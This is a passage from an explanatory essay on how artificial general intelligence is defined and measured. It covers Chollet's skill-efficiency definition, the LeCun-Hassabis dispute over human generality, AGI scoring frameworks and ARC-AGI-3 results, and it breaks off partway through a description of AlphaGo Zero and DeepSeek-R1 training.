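François Chollet, in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires skills. In rough outline, his definition is

intelligence ≈ the average, over a range of tasks, of (skill reached × difficulty of generalising) ÷ (priors + experience)

"Priors" are what the system had built in or knew at the start, "experience" is how much it practised, and "difficulty of generalising" is how far the new situations differ from the ones it practised on. Suppose two players start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard at chess, one after 1,000 games and the other after 10 million. By this definition, the first is far more intelligent, even though both are equally skilled.

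A machine can therefore be the best chess player in the world and have almost no intelligence. Legg and Hutter had similarly written that if someone changed the rules of chess, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until engineers reworked it. A later program, AlphaZero, used a single method to learn chess, Go and shogi, but it learned each game separately and needed to play millions of games against itself.

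Chollet defines intelligence relative to a range of tasks and thinks that general AI should be compared with people, who are general only in a limited sense. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence in humans* (2022) concludes from his definition that generality is a matter of degree. Goldfeder and colleagues call limited generality a contradiction in terms. But people often use the word "general" this way. A general practitioner, for example, treats a wide range of illnesses but can't perform heart surgery.

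Chollet's definition can be hard to apply. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), for example, warns that the puzzles he designed to test for intelligence as he defines it may measure only aptitude for one kind of puzzle.

### The case that people are specialists

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that evolution made people specialists in surviving in the physical world. They reason that a trait that helps an organism in one way of life often harms it in another, so selection tends to favour animals that are very good at what matters in their surroundings over animals that are moderately good at everything. In their view, people adapt extremely well, but only within the range of tasks they evolved to handle.

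Their first evidence is Moravec's paradox, a pattern Moravec noticed in 1976. Walking across a cluttered room feels easier than playing chess, yet computers mastered chess long before robots could walk well. LeCun still thought in February 2026 that no robot could do what a cat can do, according to Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*. The usual explanation is that walking feels easy because we have so much evolved machinery for it. If so, how hard a task feels is a poor guide to how hard it is. But it doesn't follow that human intelligence is narrow, because someone can do a great many things and still find some much easier than others.

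Chess provides the second piece of evidence. Many people consider Magnus Carlsen the greatest player of all time, but Goldfeder and colleagues argue that he is not good compared with the best computers, and that it is no longer particularly difficult to write a program that plays much better than he does. They conclude that humans are bad at chess and that Carlsen is just less bad than other people. In LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a published conversation, LeCun points out that anyone can buy a $30 gadget that will beat them at chess.

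This is a good reason to doubt that people come anywhere near the best possible play, but as an argument about generality it relies on a strange standard. Before a computer first beat a reigning world champion in a match, in 1997, everyone would have called Kasparov good at chess. Goldfeder and colleagues could answer that Deep Blue only exposed a weakness that had always been there, but then we couldn't call anyone good at anything without knowing what the best possible machine could do. And someone who learns chess at ten, cooking at twenty and bookkeeping at forty has shown adaptability, even if a specialised machine beats them at all three.

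The paper mentions echolocation only in passing, but it is a more convincing example. Some blind people learn to detect obstacles by clicking their tongues and listening for the echoes, but they perceive far less detail than bats do, partly because most bat calls are too high for humans to hear. Still, echolocation is a useful task with plenty of structure to learn, evolution has solved it more than once, and people achieve only modest results with practice. A long list of such tasks would be strong evidence that human adaptability is limited.

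Finally, Goldfeder and colleagues argue that people feel general only because they can't perceive their own blind spots. LeCun told the summit audience that we can only imagine problems we can understand. He is right that feeling general doesn't prove that we are, but it isn't evidence against it either, because a mind with no blind spots would feel the same. People also know about quite a few of their blind spots. They can describe what it would mean to play chess like a computer or to see with sound, and they know they can't do either.

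The weakest part of the case is the claim that human intelligence covers only tasks that people evolved to deal with. Nobody evolved to read, play the violin or fly a helicopter, so the claim is false unless those skills count as such tasks. If they count simply because people can learn them, no learned skill could ever be evidence against the claim. A more careful version would be that people build new skills out of old ones, as reading probably depends on an older ability to recognise shapes. That is plausible, but it allows an enormous variety of skills.

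### LeCun and Hassabis

The disagreement became public in December 2025. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that LeCun dismissed the concept in those words on a podcast. He said people are bad at chess because they can't hold enough positions in memory to search through the possible moves. Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence.

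Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent in the kinds of problem it learns from. But he argued that brains, and the large models behind today's AI, can in principle learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data, because they are approximate Turing machines. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can carry out any computation any other computer can.

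Goldfeder and colleagues deny confusing the two ideas, since they think people have neither kind of intelligence. They consider it far from obvious that the brain is even approximately a Turing machine. But they say it wouldn't matter if it were, because real people have finite memory, time and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

Time limits what a person can compute. With a pencil and enough paper, a person could in principle carry out the instructions of a chess program by hand, but choosing a single move would probably take longer than a lifetime. At one step a second, without sleep, they would complete about 1.6 billion steps in fifty years. An ordinary processor does that in a second or two.

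Hassabis's standard is also too easy to meet. With enough added memory, the chip in LeCun's $30 gadget could run any program, yet no one thinks the gadget is generally intelligent. Following any set of instructions is very different from working out the right instructions from experience. Hassabis did say "learning", but the comparison with a Turing machine supports only the claim about following instructions.

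He gave better evidence in the same exchange when he pointed out that people invented chess in the first place, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. This is evidence of adaptability, which LeCun and his co-authors need to argue against.

### Counting what a brain could compute

According to Goldfeder and colleagues, there are so many possible functions that people can represent only an infinitesimal fraction of them.

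Take tasks that consist of looking at n yes-or-no inputs and giving a yes-or-no answer. There are 2^n possible patterns of input. A function assigns an answer to each pattern, so there are

2^(2^n) functions

Two binary inputs can form four patterns, and 16 different functions can map those patterns to a binary output. With five inputs, there are more than 4 billion functions. LeCun uses the example of vision with a million inputs, which gives about 10^301,030 patterns. The number of functions is 2 raised to the number of patterns.

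Now suppose that B bits are enough to describe a brain completely. There are only 2^B different descriptions, and two brains with the same description will give the same answers, so brains can realise at most 2^B functions. Learning changes which description is true of a brain, but it doesn't add to the number of possible descriptions. The share of all functions that brains can realise is therefore at most

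2^B ÷ 2^(2^n) = 2^(B − 2^n)

Listing which neurons connect to which took about 3 × 10^15 bits in the earlier calculation. Allowing 10^16 bits leaves room for the strength of every connection. There could then be a brain for every function of n inputs only if 2^n is below 10^16, so n can be at most 53. At 54 inputs, almost all functions are out of reach.

The arithmetic is correct, but the argument applies equally to every finite machine. A computer that stored one bit on each of the Earth's roughly 10^50 atoms would fail in the same way beyond 166 inputs. So the counting argument can't show that people are more specialised than the machines that beat them at chess.

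The count also includes functions that nobody would want to learn. Almost all of them have no pattern, so the only way to describe one is to list its output for every possible input. Being unable to learn such a list is nothing like being unable to echolocate. In the conversation with Manyika, LeCun observed that by any measure of complexity, almost everything looks random and only a tiny number of things look simple. He took this as a reason why no intelligence can be completely general. It is at least as good a reason to ignore the random part and ask how much of the rest people can learn, which we can't find out by counting.

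The counting argument doesn't refute Hassabis either, because it applies to a system with fixed memory, and he imagined one with as much memory as it needs. Such a system could compute any function with a finite number of possible inputs by storing every answer in a table.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

LeCun and his co-authors also rely on the no-free-lunch theorem, a mathematical result from the 1990s. Applied to learning, the theorem means that if all possible problems are equally likely, every learning method does equally well on average on cases it hasn't seen.

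An example with three points, A, B and C, shows why. The correct answer at each point is either 0 or 1, so there are eight possible functions. Two learners see the answers at A and B and have to predict the answer at C. One always predicts the same answer as at B, and the other always predicts the opposite.

| Correct answers at A, B, C | Learner who predicts "same as B" | Learner who predicts "opposite of B" |
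|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | right | wrong |
| 0, 0, 1 | wrong | right |
| 0, 1, 0 | wrong | right |
| 0, 1, 1 | right | wrong |
| 1, 0, 0 | right | wrong |
| 1, 0, 1 | wrong | right |
| 1, 1, 0 | wrong | right |
| 1, 1, 1 | right | wrong |

Each learner predicts C correctly for four of the eight functions, and no rule can do better. Whatever the answers at A and B, exactly two functions fit them, one with a 0 at C and one with a 1, so any prediction is right for one and wrong for the other.

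Suppose the three points lie in a row and we know that the answer changes at most once along it. This rules out 0, 1, 0 and 1, 0, 1. Of the six functions left, "same as B" is right about four and "opposite of B" about two. If we know that the answer never changes, "same as B" is always right. It also has an advantage if 0, 1, 0 and 1, 0, 1 are possible but less likely than the other functions.

The theorem therefore loses its force if the world is known to have structure, and ours has a great deal. Neighbouring places tend to have similar weather, objects stay where people put them, and the laws of physics are the same this week as last week. Nobody can prove that this will continue, but all learning from experience depends on it. Legg and Hutter gave essentially this answer to a critic who had used the theorem against them. The theorem requires all problems to have equal weight, but their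 formula gives simple environments more weight than complex ones.

The theorem therefore gives the 2026 paper less support than it needs. Goldfeder and colleagues use it to reject any definition of AGI that covers everything computable, and LeCun told Manyika that it means any learning system can learn only a small number of tasks efficiently. They are right that no method can be best at every possible problem without assuming anything about the world. But the problems that people and machines meet are far from an equal sample of all possible problems, so a single method could still be good at most of them. The paper's own replacement for AGI, a system that can quickly learn any useful task, depends on useful tasks sharing structure.

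The paper also makes a separate argument about energy. If a system spreads a finite amount of energy over infinitely many tasks, each task gets practically nothing. This assumes that every task needs its own equal share, but a child who has learned to count apples doesn't need to start again with pears. The tasks also don't have to matter equally. If the first has a weight of ½, the next ¼ and so on, a system that does only the first ten perfectly earns 99.9 per cent of the total. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks are related, although it can hurt when they compete for the same capacity.

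They have a better argument, based on the difficulty of computation, that also holds in a structured world. Many planning problems become unmanageable as they grow, at least in the worst case. LeCun's example is finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities. For 20 cities there are about 6 × 10^16 possible trips. In the 1950s the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon built the General Problem Solver, a program based on the idea that a machine can solve any problem by searching if it can recognise a solution. LeCun told Manyika that Newell and Simon hadn't realised the search is usually far too long. A specialist can often avoid a long search by using features of its own kind of problem. This is a reason to expect specialists to beat generalists at many tasks, but the difficulty of computation limits machines as well as people.

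### Whether tools count

People wrote the chess programs that beat Magnus Carlsen, so his defeats aren't obviously failures of human intelligence. LeCun mentions that a mathematician could once make a career of filling in tables of logarithms, which computers now produce much better. But people invented both computers and the tables, which let them multiply large numbers by adding small ones.

Writing, mathematics and machines also relieve the limits that Goldfeder and colleagues raised against Hassabis. Paper extends memory, and mathematics saves time. Adding the numbers from 1 to 1,000 takes 999 additions, unless you know that the sum is 1,000 × 1,001 ÷ 2. Machines save far more time. Anyone with a chess program on their phone can now beat Carlsen, and anyone with a sonar set can find a submarine by its echo.

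When a person copies chess moves from a phone, the phone is arguably the one playing. Building it took the work of millions of people over centuries, so it is weak evidence about what a single brain can do. But Carlsen also depends on what he learned from others. Without that he would lack counting, most of language and the rules of chess, and he couldn't play at all. The breadth of an ordinary adult's abilities also depends partly on schooling.

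Whether to count tools as part of intelligence depends on what we want to know. To compare a brain with a machine as learners, we should give both the same tools and teaching. If a person with a phone gets credit for a chess program's moves, so should a language model that can call up the program. To find out what humanity can achieve, we should count everything it has built. Carlsen's losses to chess programs are evidence about unaided brains, but a poor measure of a civilisation that can produce those programs on demand.

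Tools add more to what people can do than to what they can understand. LeCun hopes that AI will model cellular processes too complex for any single human to understand. A biologist could use such a model's predictions to design a drug without being able to follow how the model reached them. So tools are much stronger evidence that people can get almost anything done than that they could understand anything.

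### What is left to disagree about

The breadth of human abilities isn't in dispute. Goldfeder and colleagues call the abilities of an educated person truly remarkable, and LeCun has no doubt that machines will one day match people in every domain. Universality isn't in dispute either, so the open question is how adaptable people are, meaning how many of the tasks that have some structure to learn they could learn, how quickly and how well.

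Neither side has measured how general human intelligence is. Hassabis picks science and aircraft as examples, and LeCun picks chess and route planning. Legg and Hutter sketched a fairer method in 2007, which is to generate environments at random from short programs and compare the rewards that different agents get in them. People could take part, but their scores would depend on how the environments were presented. Rats learn some relationships much more easily through smell than through their other senses, and a person might miss a pattern in a stream of digits that would be obvious in a picture.

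The rest of the disagreement is about what "general" means. LeCun judges intelligence by whether someone can solve new problems without prior training, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* (2026). That is close to Chollet's definition, and it is also the ability Hassabis admires in the hunter-gatherer brains that produced science. Neither people nor machines will ever be general if the word means unlimited. If it means able to learn a wide range of unfamiliar things, people are the most general animals we know of, though a machine could be more general.

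## Human abilities as the standard for measuring AI

Most definitions of AGI compare machines with people, however general people turn out to be. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, discuss nine proposed definitions, including the one in OpenAI's charter, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Measuring a machine against such a definition requires deciding which abilities to test, which people to compare it with, and how to combine the results. These decisions can make the same system look close to human level or far from it.

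### Ten areas of ability

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of "a well-educated adult". Its list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which is based on more than a century of factor analysis, a method of finding groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. People with large vocabularies usually know a lot of facts too, so the theory treats both as signs of one broad ability. The theory places general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and visual processing below it, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom. Most major intelligence tests now follow this scheme.

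Hendrycks and colleagues turned the broad abilities into ten areas worth 10 per cent each, and a score of 100 per cent means AGI. They describe the tasks but don't provide a fixed set of questions. Anyone can try the tasks on a model and grade the answers, but two graders may disagree.

| Area | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete | 8% | 9% |
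| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in algebra or calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out an unstated sorting rule from feedback | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address someone mentioned earlier in the day | 0% | 0% |
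| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil, and don't make up facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Find the way to the centre of a maze | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two rhythms are the same | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Multiply 9 × 10 × 11 quickly | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4. Ten of those points came from sight and hearing, where GPT-4 scored zero. Neither model could store new long-term memories, which Hendrycks and colleagues compare to amnesia. Developers often work around this by giving a model a very long input, such as all the code for a project, but that gets expensive and fails on work that builds up over days or weeks. Both models are now more than a year old, so these totals don't show how newer ones would do.

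The list leaves out bodily abilities. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) explains that one version of the psychological theory has 16 broad abilities, and that Hendrycks and colleagues dropped six of them, including smell, touch and control of movement. They wanted to measure the mind, not the quality of its sensors and muscles.

A more serious problem is that nobody knows whether a test designed for people measures the same thing in a machine. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* treats this as an open question that the theory's success with people can't settle. Repeating a long list of digits is a sign of good working memory in a person, but any computer can do it. Factor analysis also describes how people differ. People who do well in one area tend to do well in the others, which is why an hour of testing can reveal a lot about someone.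 GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and nothing for storing memories, so its success on a few tasks is a much poorer guide to what else it can do.

Weighting the ten areas equally is also a choice, as Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. GPT-5 scored zero on memory storage and earned 57 of the 90 points available in the other nine areas. If memory storage counted for 30 per cent of the total and the other areas shared the remaining 70, GPT-5's score would fall from 57 per cent to about 44 per cent (57/90 × 70).

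### Two systems with the same average

Suppose one system scores 60 per cent in all ten areas, and another scores 100 per cent in five and 20 per cent in the other five. Both average 60 per cent, but they would be useful for very different things. If the second system is strong at mathematics and weak at memory, it might prove a theorem that the first could not, but forget a customer's complaint by the next morning.

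Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that a plain average lets great strength in one area make up for failure in another. He replaces it with a family of averages,

score = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) ÷ 10)^(1/p)

where s₁ to s₁₀ are the scores in the ten areas. With p = 1 this is the ordinary average. As p gets smaller, low scores count for more.

| Way of combining the scores | Even system | Uneven system |
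|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average (p = 1) | 60% | 60% |
| Geometric mean (p approaching 0) | 60% | 45% |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 60% | 33% |
| Weakest area only | 60% | 20% |

Fourati's own measure averages the results for all values of p from −1 to 1. GPT-5 scores 24 per cent on this measure and GPT-4 only 7 per cent. The ordinary average he starts from for GPT-5 is 58 per cent, a point higher than the total above. He finds it encouraging that 24 per cent is closer than 58 per cent to GPT-5's scores of about 10 to 18 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a difficult set of visual puzzles. But rough agreement with one benchmark is weak support when there are so many to choose from.

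His numbers also depend on an arbitrary constant. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, however good the other scores are, so Fourati replaces zeros with one in a million. This gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16 per cent. Using one in a billion would have given about 8 per cent.

No single formula for combining the scores suits every kind of work. A long project usually needs memory, reading and reasoning together, so the weakest of them limits the result. Proving a theorem requires only a few of the ten areas, and a low score for music is irrelevant. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing the whole profile of scores. They note that a system could score 90 per cent overall and still be severely limited if the missing 10 per cent were memory storage.

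### Which people to compare with

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind define levels of performance rather than a single threshold. An "Emerging" system (Level 1) performs as well as an unskilled person or somewhat better. A "Competent" system (Level 2) does at least as well as the median skilled adult, and an "Expert" system (Level 3) reaches the 90th percentile. According to *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), Level 4 requires reaching the 99th percentile and Level 5 requires outperforming everyone.

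Each level applies separately to narrow and general systems. Morris and colleagues placed the chess computer Deep Blue at Level 4 among narrow systems and the chatbots of September 2023 at Level 1 among general ones. A general system reaches a level by performing at that standard on most non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. It could therefore be a "Competent AGI" and still fail badly at a minority of tasks, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues require success in all ten areas. Morris and colleagues also do not specify which tasks to include.

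In March 2026 a Google DeepMind team published a more detailed plan, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). It also names ten abilities, but its list includes attention, social understanding and metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking). The team would give people and machines the same tasks under the same conditions and report the percentage of people the machine beats on each ability, without combining these into a total score. The team has no results yet because it found large gaps in the existing tests of attention, learning, metacognition and social understanding.

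The two Google DeepMind frameworks compare machines with different groups of people. Morris and colleagues use adults who have the skill in question, while Burnell and colleagues use a representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. For example, a machine translating a letter from Norwegian would need almost no Norwegian to beat the median adult in most countries, but it would need to be fluent to beat the median person who reads Norwegian.

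Requiring human-level performance in everything is also a higher standard than it seems. Burnell and colleagues give the example of a system that scores above the human median on all ten abilities. If the abilities were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 (2^10) would do the same. Because people who are good at one thing tend to be good at others, the true share is larger, but it must be well under half. A system could therefore fall short of this standard and still have a better profile than most of the people it is compared with.

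### ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize, a foundation that Chollet co-founded, takes a different approach. It looks for tasks that are "easy for humans, hard for AI", as *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) puts it. Its latest test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of 135 small turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to explore, guess the goal and work out how to reach it. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes how the scoring works. The score for each level of a game is

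(number of actions a person needs ÷ number of actions the AI needs)²

with a maximum of 1. If a person needs 10 actions and the AI needs 100, the AI gets 1 per cent for that level. Only actions that change the game count, so a system can do as much computation as it likes between moves.

When the test came out in March 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best score, 0.37 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol later reached 7.8 per cent, and in July Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent under one set-up and 99.9 per cent under another. An EconoTimes article on Astra's results (2026) still gave both figures at the end of October.

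The set-ups differ in what the model can remember. In the Standard set-up, it keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, using features that OpenAI built for its own models. This matters more than the model's reasoning effort. TNW reported in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that Astra scored 96.7 per cent under the Provider Adapter even with reasoning effort set to "none". TNW admitted that it had earlier compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent without mentioning that the scores came from different set-ups. Under the same set-up, the improvement from Sol to Astra was from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent.

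OpenAI had complained about the Standard set-up in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The company was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol solved long-standing open problems in mathematics but did badly at simple games. With its reasoning preserved between moves, the model scored 38.3 per cent. This is almost five times 7.8 per cent, not the title's three times, so the two figures may come from different sets of games. Chollet, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, responded that general settings available to every customer are fair, but software made specially for the benchmark is not.

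There is a reasonable case for each set-up. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* argues that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the Standard set-up, which also treats every company's models alike. But the human players could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier, so the Provider Adapter is arguably closer to their conditions. Part of the uneven profile that puzzled OpenAI came from testing a model that kept losing its earlier reasoning.

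### What a full score would show

An almost perfect score is good evidence that a machine can learn an unfamiliar game of this kind from very little experience. In one run under the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected that machines would still need more actions than people even after they could solve the games, but this prediction was proved wrong within six months.

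The human baseline is less precise than it looks. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, and people can solve "100%" of the games in the sense that at least one person solved each game, though an individual player might fail several. In March, The Decoder described the baseline as the second-best of ten first-time players. ARC Prize's September post describes it as the median among players who completed the level, which excludes everyone who gave up. The choice can change scores substantially. If the second-best player takes 10 actions and a typical player takes 15, the typical player scores (10/15)², or 44 per cent, against the first baseline.

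Practice could also explain part of a high score. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. Opus 5 improved on its predecessor by much less on Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning, than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It did worse than its predecessor on one game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. Ning thinks these results are consistent with training on similar puzzles, though his test can't show what training data Anthropic used. No such comparison is reported here for Astra, so it isn't known how much practice contributed to its score.

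The games are also simpler than running a household or a research project, because the same action in the same situation always has the same result and every game has a definite end. When ARC Prize launched the test, it warned that a full score would not prove that a system was AGI, and it does not claim that Astra is AGI.

The choice of tasks is also one-sided. A test made up of tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines will make any machine look less capable than a fair sample of tasks would. When machines catch up, the designers look for new tasks of the same kind. This is a sensible way to find out what machines still can't do, but it can't show what they do better than people, because the designers leave those tasks out.

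### Has human-level AI arrived?

In 2026 *Nature* published *Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear*, by Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks. Goldfeder and colleagues cite it as a claim that AGI has already arrived, and they blame such claims on the many conflicting definitions of AGI. They also reject the idea, which they attribute to the article, that language ability is enough. To show what language leaves out, they point to a test proposed by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine has to make coffee in a kitchen it has never seen.

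Whether Chen and his co-authors are right depends heavily on the standard used for AGI. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig made a similar claim about chatbots in 2023, and Morris and colleagues agreed only that those systems had reached Level 1. By that standard, AGI arrived years ago. Level 2 is much harder to judge because it requires a system to perform as well as a median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, and there is no agreed list of those tasks. By the standard of Hendrycks and colleagues, a system that can't store long-term memories isn't AGI. OpenAI defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work, and EconoTimes noted that the company had reported no result for Astra on GDPval, its test of such work.

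So the claim may be true in one common sense and false in another. Someone who wants to know whether a machine could take over a particular job will learn more from the machine's profile of abilities than from knowing whether the claim is true.

### The case for comparing machines with people

Hendrycks and colleagues call people "the only existing example of general intelligence". A list of abilities taken from people at least describes a combination that is known to work, while one made up from scratch might leave out something essential, and nobody would find out until the machine failed.

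Human scores also help us interpret a machine's score. A score of 62 per cent on a new test could be excellent or terrible, but if the machine beat nine in ten people on the same questions, we know it did well by human standards. Testing people can also expose bad questions, since a question that nobody can answer may contain a mistake.

Finally, people designed most work for other people. Forms, meetings, computer screens and vague instructions from a manager require a worker who can read, listen, remember last week and guess what someone meant. A machine that can't do one of these things will need help, however good it is at the rest. This is a good practical reason to measure AI against human abilities, but only for machines meant to take over human jobs as they are. Burnell and colleagues add that researchers still have to show how a weakness in each ability affects real work.

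### What the human standard misses

Some machines have abilities that people lack. Burnell and colleagues mention sensing distance with lasers and producing a picture directly, without hands. Language models also take in text without seeing or hearing it. The framework includes this ability but only requires an AGI to understand a text at least as well as a person reading it, so far better understanding would earn no extra credit.

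The score from Hendrycks and colleagues has the same ceiling. GPT-5 already received the full 10 per cent for mathematics, where the sample questions are at the level of school competitions and first-year calculus. A later model that solves open research problems would get the same 10 per cent.

A human standard can also include abilities that a useful machine doesn't need. Hendrycks and colleagues give marks for judging music, recognising celebrities and drawing circles quickly with a mouse. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, would score close to zero. That score would be fair as a measure of general intelligence, which AlphaFold lacks, but it wouldn't mean that AlphaFold is unimportant.

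The ceiling is most worrying for dangerous skills. Science counts for 2 per cent of the total score, as part of general knowledge. A machine that could design a new virus might gain no more from that skill than from knowing school biology, and could still have a low overall score because it can't remember a grocery list. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that an AI able to cause a pandemic or attack power grids could arrive before AGI. Morris and colleagues also warn that a system might become very good at chemical engineering before it is any good at ethical reasoning. A government that waited for AGI before acting could be too late, so governments need separate tests for the skills that could do the most harm.

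Progress in AI can be defined without reference to human abilities. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes it as an increase in a system's hypothetical score on Legg and Hutter's measure, across all computable tasks or some other very broad set. But no one can calculate that score exactly, so anyone who wants to estimate it has to choose a sample of tasks, and will probably pick ones that make sense to people.

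### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace AGI with a goal they call Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI). An SAI could learn to outdo people at any task they can do, and could also learn useful tasks they can't. It wouldn't need to be good at everything from the start. They propose measuring progress by how quickly a system learns new tasks, and object to testing it against a fixed checklist of human skills.

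This measure avoids some of the problems above. It has no ceiling at human level, and a machine can earn credit for folding proteins. It also accounts for the new tasks that keep arising, which a checklist can't cover. In these respects it is a better goal for researchers than a perfect score in ten areas.

The definition still relies on human performance and judgement. Testing whether an AI can "outdo people at any task people can do" requires finding out how well people do those tasks. For tasks beyond human ability, someone has to decide which ones are useful. Goldfeder and colleagues mention economic value and agreement within society as possible criteria, both of which depend on people's judgement, and leave the choice to others.

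The choice affects the measurement. Suppose one system learns to diagnose a rare disease in an hour and to fold laundry in a hundred hours, and another does the reverse. Their average learning speed is the same. To say which is ahead, we have to decide how much each task matters, which is another form of the weighting problem in Hendrycks and colleagues' work.

"Speed" needs a definition too. It could mean hours, examples, attempts, electricity or money, and a system can be fast by one of these and slow by another. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra needed about half as many actions as people did, but its run under the Standard set-up cost about $26,000. ARC Prize puts the electricity that a human brain would use in a 90-minute session at about 0.6 cents, though the full cost of a human player was $115 a session. A definition also has to specify when a task counts as learned and how to allow for what the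 system already knew, as Chollet's does.

Goldfeder and colleagues criticise definitions based on performance because testing whether a system meets them would take an endless list of tasks. Testing how fast a system can learn anything useful has the same problem, so they would also have to test a sample of tasks and hope it is representative. Learning speed is still worth measuring, particularly for a machine that will face new tasks, but people would have to choose which tasks to include.

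## Whether imitating human thinking limits a machine

AI is usually measured against people and also learns mainly from them, and a machine that learns by copying people might never do much better than they do. Whether this is a real danger depends on what is copied. A machine can copy what people do, such as the moves they play in a game, or the steps by which they reason, such as the working in a mathematics textbook. Its builders can also copy mechanisms in the brain, such as the way animals learn from reward. An objection to copying one of these may not apply to the others. Someone who thinks grandmasters' moves are a poor guide for a chess computer can still think the brain's way of learning is a good one.

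### Go without human games

AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, learned first by predicting the moves of human experts and then by playing against itself. In March 2016 it defeated Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. DeepMind then wanted to train a program without human games because human knowledge is too expensive, too unreliable or unavailable for some problems (Silver and Hassabis, 2017, *AlphaGo Zero*).

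The new program, AlphaGo Zero, started with random moves and learned only from its own games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe the method. A neural network looks at the board and gives each possible move a probability, p. It also estimates the winner, v. Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations of how play might continue, which produce a better set of move probabilities, π. When the game ends, the program records the winner, z, as +1 or −1. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

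(z − v)² − Σ π log p, added up over the possible moves

plus a small term that keeps the weights from growing too large. The first part penalises bad predictions of the winner. The second penalises move probabilities that differ from those the simulations produced.

A network that imitates people can use the same second part, with the human player's move in place of π. But the human games never get better, whereas π improves along with the network, because a better network improves the search that produces π.

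AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, then beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. This result doesn't isolate the effect of training without human games, because AlphaGo Zero also had a newer network design. Silver and colleagues estimated that the new design alone added about 1,200 points on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning 75 per cent of games.

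In one of two fairer comparisons, the researchers trained a network of the same design as AlphaGo Zero to predict expert moves. This imitation-trained network predicted human moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but it played worse. AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of starting to train.

The second comparison was with AlphaGo Master, which used the new design and training method along with human games and some hand-made inputs. It had beaten top professionals 60–0 online, so the human games clearly hadn't limited it to human level. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat it 89 games to 11. Starting from human games may therefore put a program at a lasting disadvantage, although the hand-made inputs could explain part of the difference.

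AlphaGo Zero rediscovered several standard human corner sequences and later preferred variations that no one had known. It was surprisingly late to understand "ladders", long capturing sequences that human players learn early. Scientific American quoted DeepMind's claim that the method was "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge." The claim is fair for Go. Go has exact rules and a definite winner, and a computer can play millions of games in a few days, but few other tasks have these features.

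### Reasoning without worked examples

The Chinese company DeepSeek tried something similar with mathematical and scientific reasoning. Developers had usually taught models to reason by showing them worked solutions. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) argues that this can hold a model back, partly because people's written solutions often leave out the checking and rethinking. DeepSeek therefore trained a model called R1-Zero without worked examples. It rewarded the model for correct final answers, which a computer could check, and for keeping to a simple format.

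R1-Zero wrote 16 answers to each question. If answer i earned the reward rᵢ, its "advantage" was

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward of the 16) ÷ standard deviation of the 16 rewards

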